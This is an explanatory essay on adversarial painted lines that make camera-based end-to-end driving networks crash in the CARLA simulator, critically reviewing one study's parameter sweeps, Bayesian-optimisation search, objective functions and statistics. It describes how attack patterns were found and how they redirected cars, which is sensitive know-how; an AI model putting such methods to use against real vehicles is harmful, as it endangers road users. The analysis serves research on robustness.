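# Which properties of adversarial patterns make vision-based driving models fail, and how we can tell

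## Driving models, painted patterns and three kinds of claim

Cars that steer by camera rely on software trained on pictures of roads, and a change to the road surface can make that software fail. Researchers call a change chosen to cause this failure an adversarial pattern; painted lines and printed patches are the usual examples. In an early case, described in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) put black lines on a simulated road where the car had to follow a bend to the right. On the unmarked road, the model's steering output was +0.58, on a scale from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). With two black lines, the output was −0.18, and the car went left and crashed.

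Boloor and colleagues argue that such lines would confuse few human drivers because they look much like skid marks, though the researchers did not test this on drivers. They explain the crash by saying that the model mistook the lines for a curb and steered away from it. That may be right, but the lines' angle, position, spacing or colour could also have changed the steering without the model mistaking them for a curb.

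### One network in place of several programs

Self-driving software has traditionally used separate modules for perception, planning and control. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, built a small system of this kind. One neural network labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other static object, and another judges whether the car is near an intersection. A rule-based planner then picks points for the car to drive through, keeping them at a fixed distance from the right edge on ordinary stretches of road. A controller operates the steering and pedals to reach those points. If black paint made this system fail, an engineer could check the pixel labels to see whether the network had labeled the paint as sidewalk.

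An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps camera images directly to steering and speed, or to a planned path. It has few or no intermediate outputs to inspect. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) call this a main drawback of the approach, because it makes it much harder to trace where an error began. The curb explanation is hard to check for the same reason.

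The term "end-to-end" has since widened. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current systems contain structured stages, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a list of nearby objects, and count as end-to-end because their designers train the stages together for the final driving task. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a further move towards generative methods that borrow from language and image models. The network that Boloor and colleagues attacked is of the older, narrower type, which takes in an image and outputs controls, so findings about it may not hold for its successors.

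Engineers train such networks in two main ways. In imitation learning they collect pairs of camera image and driver's action, and adjust the network until its output for each image comes close to what the driver did. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, who designed the imitation network in the painted-line study, write the aim as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

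Here oᵢ is what the car observes at one moment (the image and the current speed), cᵢ is a route command such as "turn left at the next intersection", aᵢ is the driver's action, F is the network and θ is its adjustable weights. The loss ℓ is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. It has no term for curbs or lane markings. The network may learn to use them, but only as far as they help predict the steering.

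Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that an automated agent supplied 80% of the demonstrations, which Boloor and colleagues describe as human driving. The agent received the position of its lane from the simulator, so most of the driving the network learned to copy presumably did not depend on seeing a curb.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns to drive by trial and error, without demonstrations. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. In CARLA, the score rewarded progress and speed, and penalised collisions and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Boloor and colleagues tested one imitation network and one reinforcement learning network, and concentrated on the imitation network, which drove better. On routes with a single turn, in the town used for training, it reached its goal in 89% of episodes, against 34% for the reinforcement learning network.

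The imitation network has a separate output branch for each route command. On the right-hand bend, the command was only to follow the lane, so the network had to get the direction from the image. This is perhaps why paint on the road could reverse it.

### Filters, activations and ReLU

The simulator's camera image measures 800 × 600 pixels. It is cropped at the top and bottom and shrunk to 200 × 88 before it reaches the network, so a thin line some way ahead may be only a pixel or two wide.

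Eight convolutional layers then process the image. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small grid of numbers (5 × 5 in the first layer, 3 × 3 in the others) that slides across its input. At every stop the layer multiplies the numbers in the filter by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with negative numbers on its left side and positive ones on its right gives a large sum wherever a dark area meets a bright one to its right, and a sum near zero on plain asphalt. The result then passes through a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

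a = max(0, w · x + b)

In this formula, x is the patch under the filter, w the filter, b a learned constant and a the activation, which is the output of one unit for one input. The network also rescales the sums at each layer, which is called batch normalisation. The activations of one filter at all its positions make up a feature map. The next layer runs its own filters over the feature maps of the layer before, so later units can respond to larger arrangements, such as a stripe or two edges side by side. Some layers move their filters two steps at a time, which makes the maps smaller. The fifth layer has 128 maps of 22 × 9 positions each, or about 25,000 activations. After the last convolution, fully connected layers turn the result into steering, throttle and brake. In these layers, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

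Training adjusts the numbers in these filters to reduce the driving error, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each filter responds to. They cannot simply run the network backwards, because the activations do not determine the image that produced them. For example, a zero after a ReLU could have come from any negative sum. Deconvolution, the method behind the curb explanation, projects chosen activations back into an image and has to work around this missing information.

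### Why a line on the road is not a fixed shape in the image

In much of the work on adversarial examples, the attacker adds a small calculated amount to each pixel of a single image, often too little for a person to notice, and a classifier then gives the image the wrong label. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) rejected this approach for roads in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, the first version of the painted-line study, because the changes spread over the entire image, including parts that nobody can paint, such as the sky.

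A pattern in the scene stays still while the car moves, so the camera records it from a new position in every frame. In the painted-line study, the simulator ran at ten frames per second and a typical run lasted 60 to 100 frames, or six to ten seconds. The pattern was in view for part of that time.

Over those frames the pattern grows, slides down the image and changes its angle. A little geometry gives the size of the effect. Take a level camera at height h above a flat road, and a short line straight ahead at distance d, painted at an angle θ to the direction of travel. In the image the line makes an angle φ with the vertical, where

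tan φ = (d / h) · tan θ

For a camera 1.5 metres up and a line painted at 45 degrees, φ is about 84 degrees at a distance of 15 metres, which is almost horizontal in the image, and about 63 degrees at 3 metres. The view also changes when the car turns. "The angle of the line" can therefore mean the angle on the road, which the experimenter sets, or the angle in the image the network receives, which changes from frame to frame.

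To push a car out of its lane, the pattern has to shift the steering in roughly the same direction over enough of these frames. This is one reason to study driving models and not only image classifiers. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) uses a driving agent rather than an object recogniser because a driving agent shows the effect of a continuing attack on consecutive images. The imitation network in the painted-line study has no memory of earlier frames, so the lines' earlier effects carry over only through the car's current position, heading and speed.

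### Closed loop, open loop and CARLA

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images, which its output cannot change, and the tester compares that output with what the recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its actions change what it receives next.

That feedback can amplify small errors, as Tampuu and colleagues explain. A slightly wrong output takes the car to a place the expert never visited, where the model has less relevant training data and errs further. But training can also teach the model to recover. While collecting demonstrations, Dosovitskiy and colleagues added random pushes to the steering, lasting between half a second and two seconds, so that the imitation network would learn from the expert's corrections. A pattern that disturbs the steering in one frame may therefore lead to a crash or only a brief wobble, and we can't tell which from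 that frame alone.

Comparisons from ordinary driving suggest that the two kinds of test can give very different results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the errors in seven models' planned paths on recorded data with the models' driving scores in simulation. If small errors reliably predicted good driving, the rank correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.36, which with seven models is no evidence of any relation. A newer open-loop score, which checks whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area and makes progress, predicted driving scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models, though it still misranked some of them. None of these comparisons involved adversarial patterns. Still, a change in predicted steering on recorded frames is weak evidence that a car would leave its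 lane.

Some designs are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other road users replay recorded movements while the simulator generates new views for the tested car. This would work nearly as well as a full closed loop for a pattern painted on an empty road, because the view of the paint still changes with the steering. But simulation alone cannot establish that the result carries over to real roads, as Guan and colleagues note of closed-loop simulation in general.

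CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, is an open-source simulator of urban driving. It simulates the world and renders the images, while a separate program sends it steering, throttle and brake commands and receives camera images and measurements. Researchers can use those measurements to count infractions, which are entering the opposite lane, leaving the road, or colliding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues count the first two when more than 30% of the car's footprint lies over the wrong lane or the sidewalk. Boloor and colleagues instead recorded the percentage of the footprint over each, along with the force of any collision. They also altered CARLA's source code to overlay an image file on a stretch of road. They used version 0.8.2, which had two small towns. Researchers still use later versions of CARLA; *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports experiments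 with 0.9.15.

The number of crashes with a pattern present means little unless we also know how often the model crashes without one. Even with no pattern present, the imitation network reached its goal on only 59% of one-turn routes in the second town, which was not used in training. Boloor and colleagues dealt with this by choosing scenarios in which the model committed few infractions on the unmarked road.

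### Geometric, photometric and semantic properties

People may attribute a model's failure to several kinds of properties of the lines. Geometric properties are angle, position, spacing, length and width. Photometric properties, which concern light, are the paint's colour, brightness and contrast with the asphalt. An experimenter can set both kinds as numbers, called pattern parameters, although contrast also depends on the weather and the sun.

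The painted-line study is much more informative about geometry. Boloor and colleagues varied the position and rotation of single lines and parallel pairs, and the gap between paired lines, but held length, width, colour and opacity constant. We therefore cannot tell from these tests whether grey lines would have worked as well as black ones. Colour and opacity vary only in their most general pattern type, which allows any number of lines.

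We have some reason to expect the network to be less sensitive to photometric changes. Codevilla and colleagues randomly altered the contrast, brightness and tone of training images, so the network learned to give the same steering under different light. They did not shift or rotate the images, because the correct steering would then have changed too. But changing the brightness of a whole image is quite different from adding a black stripe to a grey road, so the training method gives only a hint of how the network responds to the stripe.

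Semantic properties are a pattern's resemblances to things such as lane markings, curbs or barriers. They are harder to control and measure because no single number in a pattern generator sets them, and because resemblance depends on who or what is judging it. One could ask people what the lines look like, read the labels a segmentation network gives them, or compare the driving model's activations for lines and for curbs, but these methods might well give different answers. Resemblance also changes with the pattern's other properties. A dark band running beside the lane may look like a curb, while the same band turned across the road looks more like a tar seam. An experimenter who varies the angle therefore also varies the resemblance, so one would expect a strong effect of angle whether the network mistakes the band for a curb or merely responds to dark edges at certain slopes.

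### Association, cause and representation

Boloor and colleagues make three claims of different strengths about the painted lines. They report that successful double-line patterns on the right-hand bend were rotated between 90 and 115 degrees, that the lines made the car steer left, and that the network "misrecognized" them "as a curb".

The claim about rotation is an association, meaning that failures went together with certain values of a parameter within a certain set of tests. Supporting it requires the results of all the tests, including the patterns that had no effect, and a description of how the researchers chose which patterns to try, because a collision rate always depends on that choice. If a search program keeps returning to a region where it has already found failures, the failures it finds will cluster there even if other regions are just as bad.

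The claim that the lines made the car steer left is causal. It means that changing a property of the lines would change the failure. Testing it requires an intervention that changes one thing and keeps the scene, starting point and model the same. Simulators are good for this. Comparing the bend with and without lines is one such intervention. Sweeping over a fixed grid of angles is another, so a sweep can support a causal claim about the angle in the scenes tested. But it doesn't show which consequence of changing the angle affected the failure. Turning a line also changes how much of it lies in the car's path, where its ends fall in the image and how long it stays in view. To isolate one of these, an experimenter has to keep the others constant, which the geometry sometimes doesn't allow.

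The curb claim is about what the network's activations represent. Crash counts cannot establish it, because different internal processes could produce the same crashes. An image that marks the painted lines as important cannot establish it either, because it shows which part of the scene matters but not what the network represents it as. Better evidence would be a set of internal features that respond to both real curbs and the painted lines, but much less to other dark shapes of the same size and slope. Researchers would then have to change those features directly and find that the steering changes accordingly. Otherwise, the features might be present without contributing to the turn.

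A representational claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a few of the network's filters respond to any long dark edge on the right side of the road, and such edges usually went with steering left in training. Lines at a suitable angle would then reliably cause the crash, even though the network had no representation of a curb. The wording in the two versions of the study leaves room for this doubt. The first version attributes the crash to a resemblance to "a barrier common during left-turn scenarios", and the second to a resemblance to a "curb or barrier". The steering value of −0.18 is compatible with either explanation, and also with both being wrong.

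## Sweeping line angle, position and spacing in a simulator

The claim about rotation is based on a parameter sweep, in which the researcher fixes a grid of patterns in advance and runs the same drive with each one, including those that turn out to be harmless. Boloor and colleagues published their sweep at a conference in 2019 and a longer version, with more kinds of pattern and a search program, in a journal in 2020.

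The collision rates from 2019 are not estimates for a current car, because the two networks tested date from 2017 and some newer agents have a further stage between the network's outputs and the controls. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests on three open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents. Some attacks changed the predicted steering or made a model predict a stop, but some agents could overrule such predictions with GPS-based rules or with PID control, which keeps correcting the gap between what the car is doing and what it should be doing. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, also ran current agents in closed loop in CARLA, but they used disturbances such as camera blur from sound waves rather than paint on the road.

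### The canvas and the lines

Boloor and colleagues laid a square canvas of 200 × 200 pixels over the road, spanning its full width. They placed these canvases at selected spots, such as bends and intersections. The simulator fetched the image from a web server, so a script could swap patterns between runs without rebuilding the town. If the road is about eight metres wide, each pixel is about four centimetres wide.

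They defined four types of pattern:

| Pattern | What varies | What stays fixed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | position, rotation | length, width, colour, opacity | 2 |
| Double line (always parallel) | position, rotation, gap | length, width, colour, opacity | 3 |
| Two lines (free to be non-parallel) | position and rotation of each line | length, width, colour, opacity | 4 |
| N lines | all six properties of each line | nothing | 6 × N |

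Position runs from 0 to 200, from one side of the road to the other. Rotation runs from 0 to 180 degrees, which covers every direction because a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same. Since position is a single number, the sweep moved lines across the road but not along it, and the location of the canvas determined how early they came into view. The paper's text lists width among the parameters explored, but its table lists width as constant. The parameter counts of two and three agree with the table.

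### Runs and infraction regions

The sweep covered the three of CARLA's six driving scenarios that have no intersection: a straight road and smooth 90-degree bends to the right and left. Boloor and colleagues used both towns, both networks, and clear, rainy and sunset conditions. They don't report results separately for each condition, so we can't tell whether black lines did less harm on wet or shaded asphalt, where they may stand out less. They logged the car's speed and position in every frame, at ten frames per second. They ran up to 16 copies of the simulator at once on eight graphics cards.

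They rank the regions where a car can end up by risk. Its own lane is safe, the opposite lane is unsafe (level 1), the area off the road is dangerous (level 2), and a collision beyond that is very dangerous (level 3). This order suits a car that drifts left in right-hand traffic, because it crosses the opposite lane before it leaves the road. A car that drifts right leaves the road directly, so the same sideways error can count as level 1 to the left and level 2 to the right.

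For part of the analysis, they combine the infractions into one number. The lane measures are percentages of the car's footprint, while the simulator reports collisions as momentum, in kg·m/s, so they normalise the values but don't state how. Because collisions are measured by momentum, one fast crash may outweigh several slow ones. The two versions of the study also label the plot of the strongest patterns differently. The conference version has "collision amount" and the journal version has "collision incidence rates". A pattern that causes a few violent crashes would score high on an amount but low on a rate.

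### Double lines and single lines

Double lines caused more severe infractions than single ones. Boloor and colleagues show this in bar charts comparing no pattern, single lines and double lines in each scenario, but their text doesn't give the values. They also report that some patterns disrupted both networks and that the reinforcement learning network committed more infractions than the imitation network.

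Neither of those further results is surprising. The reinforcement learning network already drove much worse on unmarked roads, and chance alone would produce some patterns that disrupt both networks. For example, if 30% of patterns disrupted one network and 50% disrupted the other, 15% would disrupt both even if the networks had no weakness in common. Showing that they share a weakness would require an overlap clearly above the level expected by chance.

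The comparison between one line and two is confounded. Because length and width are constant, two lines put twice as much paint on the road as one and spread it over a wider strip. The sweep did not include a single line of double width, which would have separated the number of lines from the painted area. The results for the gap weakly suggest that the network reacts to the amount of dark paint in one place rather than to two separate lines. As the gap shrinks, two lines come closer to being one thick line, and close lines some way ahead would merge anyway in the small image that the network receives. If the network were reacting to two separate lines, smaller gaps should do less damage, but they did slightly more.

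Boloor and colleagues describe an increase in "the number of successful attacks" with double lines, but whether this means a higher success rate depends on how many patterns of each type they tried. The figures in the journal version are hard to reconcile. It gives 375 double-line patterns in one place, but elsewhere it gives around 375 runs for a sweep of single lines at a resolution of 20 pixels and 1,440 for double lines at the same resolution. Both can be right if the 375 double-line patterns came from a grid about four times coarser. With 375 patterns of each type, more successes would mean a higher rate, but with 375 single-line and 1,440 double-line patterns, the number of successes would nearly quadruple even if the rate stayed the same.

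The paper lists 12,960 runs for two non-parallel lines and gives a total time of around 45 days on one graphics card. At its stated 20 to 40 seconds per run, they would take three to six days. A missing zero in the number of runs would explain the mismatch. The paper doesn't print the grid, but if it had ten positions and 36 rotations, there would be 360 single lines, close to the stated 375. Four gaps would make 1,440 double lines, as stated. Two independent lines would make 360 × 360 = 129,600 combinations, which would take exactly 45 days at 30 seconds each. This reconstruction suggests that the number of days is right and the number of runs is wrong.

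The slip does not affect any collision rate, because they never ran that grid. They instead used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next pattern. Their evidence on non-parallel lines is weaker than the text suggests. They write that success rates rose considerably with these lines and cite the bar charts, but the caption lists only no pattern, single lines and double lines.

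Their general argument is that a pattern with more freedom should succeed more often. What follows for certain is weaker. Parallel pairs are a special case of two free lines, so if f measures the damage a pattern does,

max f (two free lines) ≥ max f (parallel lines)

Allowing a wider range of patterns can only leave the worst one as bad or make it worse, but the share of patterns that cause a crash can rise or fall, because many of the added patterns are harmless.

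### Right bends, left bends and straight roads

In the sweep, cars were more likely to leave the road or collide on the right-hand bend than on the straight road or the left-hand bend. Boloor and colleagues had expected straight driving to be robust, but they call the result for right turns surprising.

The reported percentages for these three scenarios come from later runs, in which the search program chose the patterns. Each scenario had 600 runs with each of three objective functions, the quantities the search tried to maximize. The right-hand bend had the most collisions under all three objectives, at 9.5%, 24.0% and 95.2% of runs. The figures for the straight road were 0%, 2.5% and 7.5%, and no run on the left-hand bend ended in a collision.

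If we count every infraction, however, the order changes with the objective. The straight road was the safest scenario under two of the objectives. Under the other objective it was the most dangerous, with infractions in 76.2% of runs, against 42.8% on the right-hand bend and 35.4% on the left-hand bend. The right-hand bend's ranking for collisions seems reliable for these networks and places, but whether straight driving is the least vulnerable depends on which failures we count and how we choose the patterns.

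Boloor and colleagues' figures also show a leftward tendency that they do not discuss. Every run with an infraction on the straight road and the left-hand bend entered the opposite lane, which lies to the car's left, as did at least 88% of such runs on the right-hand bend. On the left-hand bend, this happened even when the search was for patterns that would push the car to the right. Perhaps the lines tended to pull this network leftwards wherever they lay. On a right-hand bend, such a pull would work against the steering the road requires and carry the car across the opposite lane and off the outer edge. On a left-hand bend, it would add to the required steering and make the car cut the corner.

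Bends have another weakness. A network that loses its cue and outputs zero steering will keep a car in its lane for a while on a straight road. On a bend of radius R, a car that stops turning is about

s² / 2R

outside its proper curve after s metres. For a radius of 20 metres and a distance of 10 metres, that is 2.5 metres, most of the width of a lane. But a lost cue cannot be the whole explanation. In the published frame from the right-hand bend, the output was −0.18 and not zero. On the left-hand bend, cars that stopped turning would have left the road on the right, and none of them did. On the straight road, the imitation network could also recover after a disturbance, an ability that Boloor and colleagues attribute to its training.

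The scenarios also differ in more than the direction of the turn. Each covers particular places in two small towns, and a car that leaves the road collides only if there is something to hit. A left-hand bend beside open ground would produce few collisions whatever the network did. Separating the effect of the turn's direction from the effect of the location would require testing many bends of each kind.

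### The peak between 90 and 115 degrees

For the right-hand bend, Boloor and colleagues numbered the 375 double-line patterns and plotted collisions against pattern number. Patterns 180 to 260, which were rotated between 90 and 115 degrees, caused the most collisions. They conclude that some parameters matter more than others. They also report that smaller gaps between the lines were slightly more effective, but they give no range for position.

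This result depends on how the patterns are numbered. If the IDs increase evenly with rotation from 0 to 180 degrees, IDs 180 to 260 correspond to about 86 to 125 degrees. The reported range lies within that, so the IDs probably follow rotation. In that case, any unbroken run of 80 IDs covers only about 40 degrees, and a narrow range of angles results from the numbering. The study's code should settle this. The xz group, which ran the study, keeps the code in a public repository called AdverseDrive.

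The peak's location and shape would still be informative. This numbering puts all the positions and gaps for one angle next to each other. If position decided whether the car crashed, the bars would rise and fall within each angle's group, and the strong patterns would form a row of separate spikes. A solid block of tall bars would mean that most pairs of lines at these angles caused collisions, wherever they lay across the road. Boloor and colleagues use the plural "peaks", but do not say how many patterns between 180 and 260 failed to cause a crash.

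The conference version calls these patterns robust, meaning that they work under different environmental conditions. The journal version describes an experiment with 375 iterations, which amounts to one run per pattern. A single run cannot show that a pattern also works in rain or on another bend. The results may pool several sets of runs, but neither version explains this.

The angle is ambiguous because Boloor and colleagues define it "with respect to the road" without stating which direction counts as zero. If zero means along the road, the strongest lines lay across it, like a tar seam; if it means across the road, they ran roughly along it, like a lane marking or a curb. A road that bends through 90 degrees also has no single direction, so the angle there presumably refers to the canvas.

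The ambiguity affects what the network received. The relation given earlier, tan φ = (d / h) · tan θ, yields these spreads for a camera at 1.5 metres:

| Lines on the road | Spread in the image at 15 m | Spread in the image at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| From straight across to 25° off | about 3° | about 13° |
| From straight ahead to 25° off | about 78° | about 43° |

If the strongest lines lay across the road, they all looked nearly horizontal in the image until the car was close, so a sensitivity to horizontal dark bands might explain their effect. If they ran along the road, their slopes in the image differed widely, and we would have to explain why such different images all sent the car to the left.

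The range is also lopsided. Lines at 115 degrees were among the strongest, but their mirror images at 65 degrees were not. A line and its mirror image have the same painted area, so area cannot explain the difference, although the slant of the lines relative to the bend might. In other comparisons between angles, some of the effect of angle would be an effect of length if the pattern generator cuts lines off at the edge of the canvas. For example, a 150-pixel line with its midpoint 20 pixels from one side would appear on the road in full if it ran parallel to that side, but only 95 pixels of it would appear if it ran at right angles to that side.

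Boloor and colleagues checked whether the crashes came from the steering. For each of the 375 patterns, they added up the steering outputs over the frames in which the pattern was in view. A low sum means a strong pull to the left. The three patterns with the lowest sums looked very similar to the three with the highest collision values. This fits the claim that the lines turned the car left, but it compares only a few extreme patterns by eye. A correlation across all 375 would have been much stronger evidence.

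### Main effects and interactions

A statement such as "smaller gaps do slightly better" is about an average, and an average can conceal a great deal. Let pᵢⱼ be the collision rate for angle i and gap j, taken over all the positions tested. Let Aᵢ be the average rate at angle i over all gaps, Gⱼ the average rate at gap j over all angles, and M the average over the whole grid. Then

main effect of angle i = Aᵢ − M

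main effect of gap j = Gⱼ − M

interaction of i and j = pᵢⱼ − Aᵢ − Gⱼ + M

A main effect is the average effect of one parameter. An interaction is what remains of a cell's collision rate after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. If every interaction is zero, narrowing the gap changes the collision rate by the same amount at every angle.

The following rates are invented, with 20 runs in each cell:

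| Angle | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100° | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 160° | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Average | 35% | 25% | 30% |

The main effect of the 100-degree angle is 65 − 30 = +35 percentage points. For the other two angles it is −20 and −15. The main effect of a narrow gap is 35 − 30 = +5 points and that of a wide gap −5, so narrowing the gap adds 10 points on average. At 100 degrees with a narrow gap, the interaction is

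80 − 65 − 35 + 30 = +10 points

With a wide gap at the same angle, the interaction is −10. At 40 and 160 degrees, the interactions are −5 for the narrow gap and +5 for the wide one, which exactly cancel the main effect of the gap.

The gap makes a difference of 30 points at 100 degrees and none at the other angles, but the bottom row shows only that narrow gaps do somewhat better on average. The size of that average also depends on which angles are tested. Adding three more angles at which the gap makes no difference would reduce the average effect of narrowing it from 10 points to 5, with no change in the network. The slight advantage that Boloor and colleagues found for smaller gaps could be a small effect at every angle or a large one at a few. We can't tell which, because they do not report the rates for each combination of angle and gap.

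It could also be noise. In the invented table, the 80% stands for 16 crashes in 20 runs. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. For the neighbouring cell, with 10 crashes in 20 runs, it runs from 30% to 70%.

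Using the normal approximation for a difference between two rates, the 30-point effect of the gap at 100 degrees has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The 10-point average effect has a margin of about 13 points, so these 120 runs would not be enough to show that narrow gaps do better on average.

The actual sweep had more runs but divided them more finely. One possible division of its 375 patterns is 25 angles, five positions and three gaps, which would give five runs for each combination of angle and gap. Four crashes out of five give an interval from 38% to 96%. Each gap would have 125 runs, and the margin on the difference between two gaps would be roughly ten points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the formula treats the runs as independent, and two patterns that differ by a small shift across the road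 will often produce nearly the same drive. Boloor and colleagues give no interval for the gap effect, and a "slightly" better result could easily fall within this margin.

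## Patterns found by optimisation and what their statistics can show

Each added parameter multiplies the size of a grid, so a full sweep of two free lines would have taken about 45 days. With ten values for each parameter, a sweep of five coloured rectangles with seven parameters each would take 10³⁵ runs. A coarser grid needs fewer runs but can miss a narrow range of harmful patterns.

Boloor and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which finds harmful patterns in far fewer runs. But many of those runs test patterns close to ones already found to be harmful, so the tested patterns are a biased sample of the possible ones.

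### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The search program treats the damage as an unknown function f(δ), where δ is the pattern's parameters (here the position and rotation of each line), and fits a statistical model that is quick to compute to the runs completed so far.

The model is a Gaussian process. For every untested pattern it gives a predicted damage μ(δ) and a standard deviation σ(δ), which expresses the uncertainty of the prediction. Before the first run the prediction is zero everywhere. Each run then pulls the predictions for similar patterns towards its result. How far this influence reaches depends on the covariance function, for which Boloor and colleagues chose a standard form called Matérn 5/2:

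k = (1 + √5·r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) · exp(−√5·r/ℓ)

Here r is the distance between the parameters of two patterns, and ℓ is a length that the program fits to the data. The correlation between two patterns is 0.52 at a distance of ℓ and 0.03 at 3ℓ, so a run with one pattern gives almost no information about distant ones.

This distance is a crude measure of how similar two patterns look. Lines at 1 degree and 179 degrees look almost the same on the road but are at opposite ends of the scale. Swapping the two lines also leaves the pattern unchanged but moves it to a different point. Unless the code corrects for this, the program has to find the same harmful pattern more than once.

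To choose the next pattern, the program calculates the expected improvement of each candidate over y_max, the highest damage found so far:

u(δ) = E[ max(0, f(δ) − y_max) ] = (μ − y_max) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_max) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. The first term favours patterns with high predicted damage, and the second favours those whose damage is uncertain. Suppose the best result so far is 10. A candidate with a prediction of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. A second candidate with a prediction of 8 but a standard deviation of 4 has an expected improvement of 0.79, so the program tests it first. If the second candidate's standard deviation were 2, its expected improvement would be 0.17, and the program would stay near the known good result.

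The simulator then runs the chosen pattern, the program adds the result to its data, and the cycle starts again. Boloor and colleagues ran 400 random patterns, which the program used to set ℓ, and then 600 guided ones. Successful patterns accumulated at about the same pace as in a purely random search for the first 400 runs, and much faster after that.

### Three objective functions

A crash is a poor target for this kind of search. Most patterns cause none, and a score of zero gives no hint of which pattern came close. Boloor and colleagues therefore tried three continuous substitutes, all calculated over the frames in which the pattern is in view. If θᵢ is the steering output in frame i, pᵢ is the car's position, and θᵢ⁰ and pᵢ⁰ are the values from a run without a pattern, the three objectives are

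steering sum = Σ θᵢ

absolute steering difference = Σ |θᵢ − θᵢ⁰|

path deviation = √( Σ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ⁰‖² )

The program maximises the last two. It maximises the steering sum to push the car right and minimises it to push the car left. Each objective had 600 runs in each scenario:

| Objective | Right-hand bend: collision / any infraction | Straight road: collision / any infraction | Left-hand bend: collision / any infraction |
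|---|---|---|---|
| Steering sum | 9.5% / 27.8% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 81.8% |
| Path deviation | 24.0% / 42.8% | 2.5% / 76.2% | 0% / 35.4% |
| Absolute steering difference | 95.2% / 100% | 7.5% / 77.3% | 0% / 99.8% |

The steering sum can miss a successful attack because the network corrects itself, though the sum seems the natural choice of measure. Suppose the steering output is −0.2 for five frames and +0.2 for the next five on a straight road. The sum is zero, the same as for a car that never moved sideways, yet this car has changed lanes. The absolute steering difference is 2.0. Boloor and colleagues saw such a case on the straight road, where the running total for a successful pattern first rose and then fell sharply. On the left-hand bend, a successful pattern also changed the throttle. The car sped up and got further along its normal path, which the steering sum does not measure.

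The absolute steering difference has drawbacks for explaining a failure. It loses the direction of the error. It also compares frames by number, so a car that speeds up and reaches the bend early adds to the total even if it steers correctly for its position. Once the car has left its lane, its camera images differ from those of the normal run for that reason alone, so part of the steering difference is a consequence of the failure. This probably helps the search find crashes, but it makes the objective a poor measure of how strongly the paint acts on the network.

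### Sending the car down another road

Boloor and colleagues also tested whether lines could make the car take a different turn at a three-way junction. They first gave the network the command for the other turn and recorded its steering. Then they restored the original command and searched for patterns that brought the steering close to the recording. They counted a run as a success only if the car took the other road without an infraction.

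| Commanded direction → direction sought | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Right → straight | 25.9% |
| Left → straight | 23.7% |
| Straight → right | 14.8% |
| Left → right | 14.3% |
| Right → left | 1.4% |
| Straight → left | 0% |

Painted lines therefore gave only loose control over the route, even when the search aimed at a specific steering record. An attack can also succeed without controlling every frame, because once the car has turned far enough to face the side road, the network may follow it without further influence from the paint.

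The two lowest rates are for leftward turns, although lines tended to pull the car left in the lane-following tests. The same paint may act differently on the network's separate branches for each command. Or the lines may have pulled the car left, but it hit something or crossed a lane, which counts as a failure here. For every configuration, the search found patterns that caused infractions. The rates for individual routes are weak evidence about direction in general, because a car entering a three-way junction has only two possible exits, so the pairs of directions come from different approaches.

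### What a collision rate from a search measures

The three collision rates on the right-hand bend, from 9.5% to 95.2%, come from the same network, the same bend and the same set of possible patterns. Only the objective differed. If c(δ) is the chance that pattern δ causes a collision, and q(δ) is the share of runs that the search spends on it, the reported rate is

R = Σ q(δ) · c(δ)

The network and the scene determine c, while the search determines q. A rate of 95.2% means that the program found a region where nearly every pattern causes a crash and stayed there. That is a serious finding about the network, but the rate doesn't show how large the region is.

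The success rate of the 400 random runs would have been easier to interpret, because it would have estimated the share of all permitted pairs of lines that cause a collision, with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. Boloor and colleagues plot the successes from these runs but do not print the rate. Their percentages are based on 600 runs, which is also the number of guided runs, so they presumably leave out the random ones.

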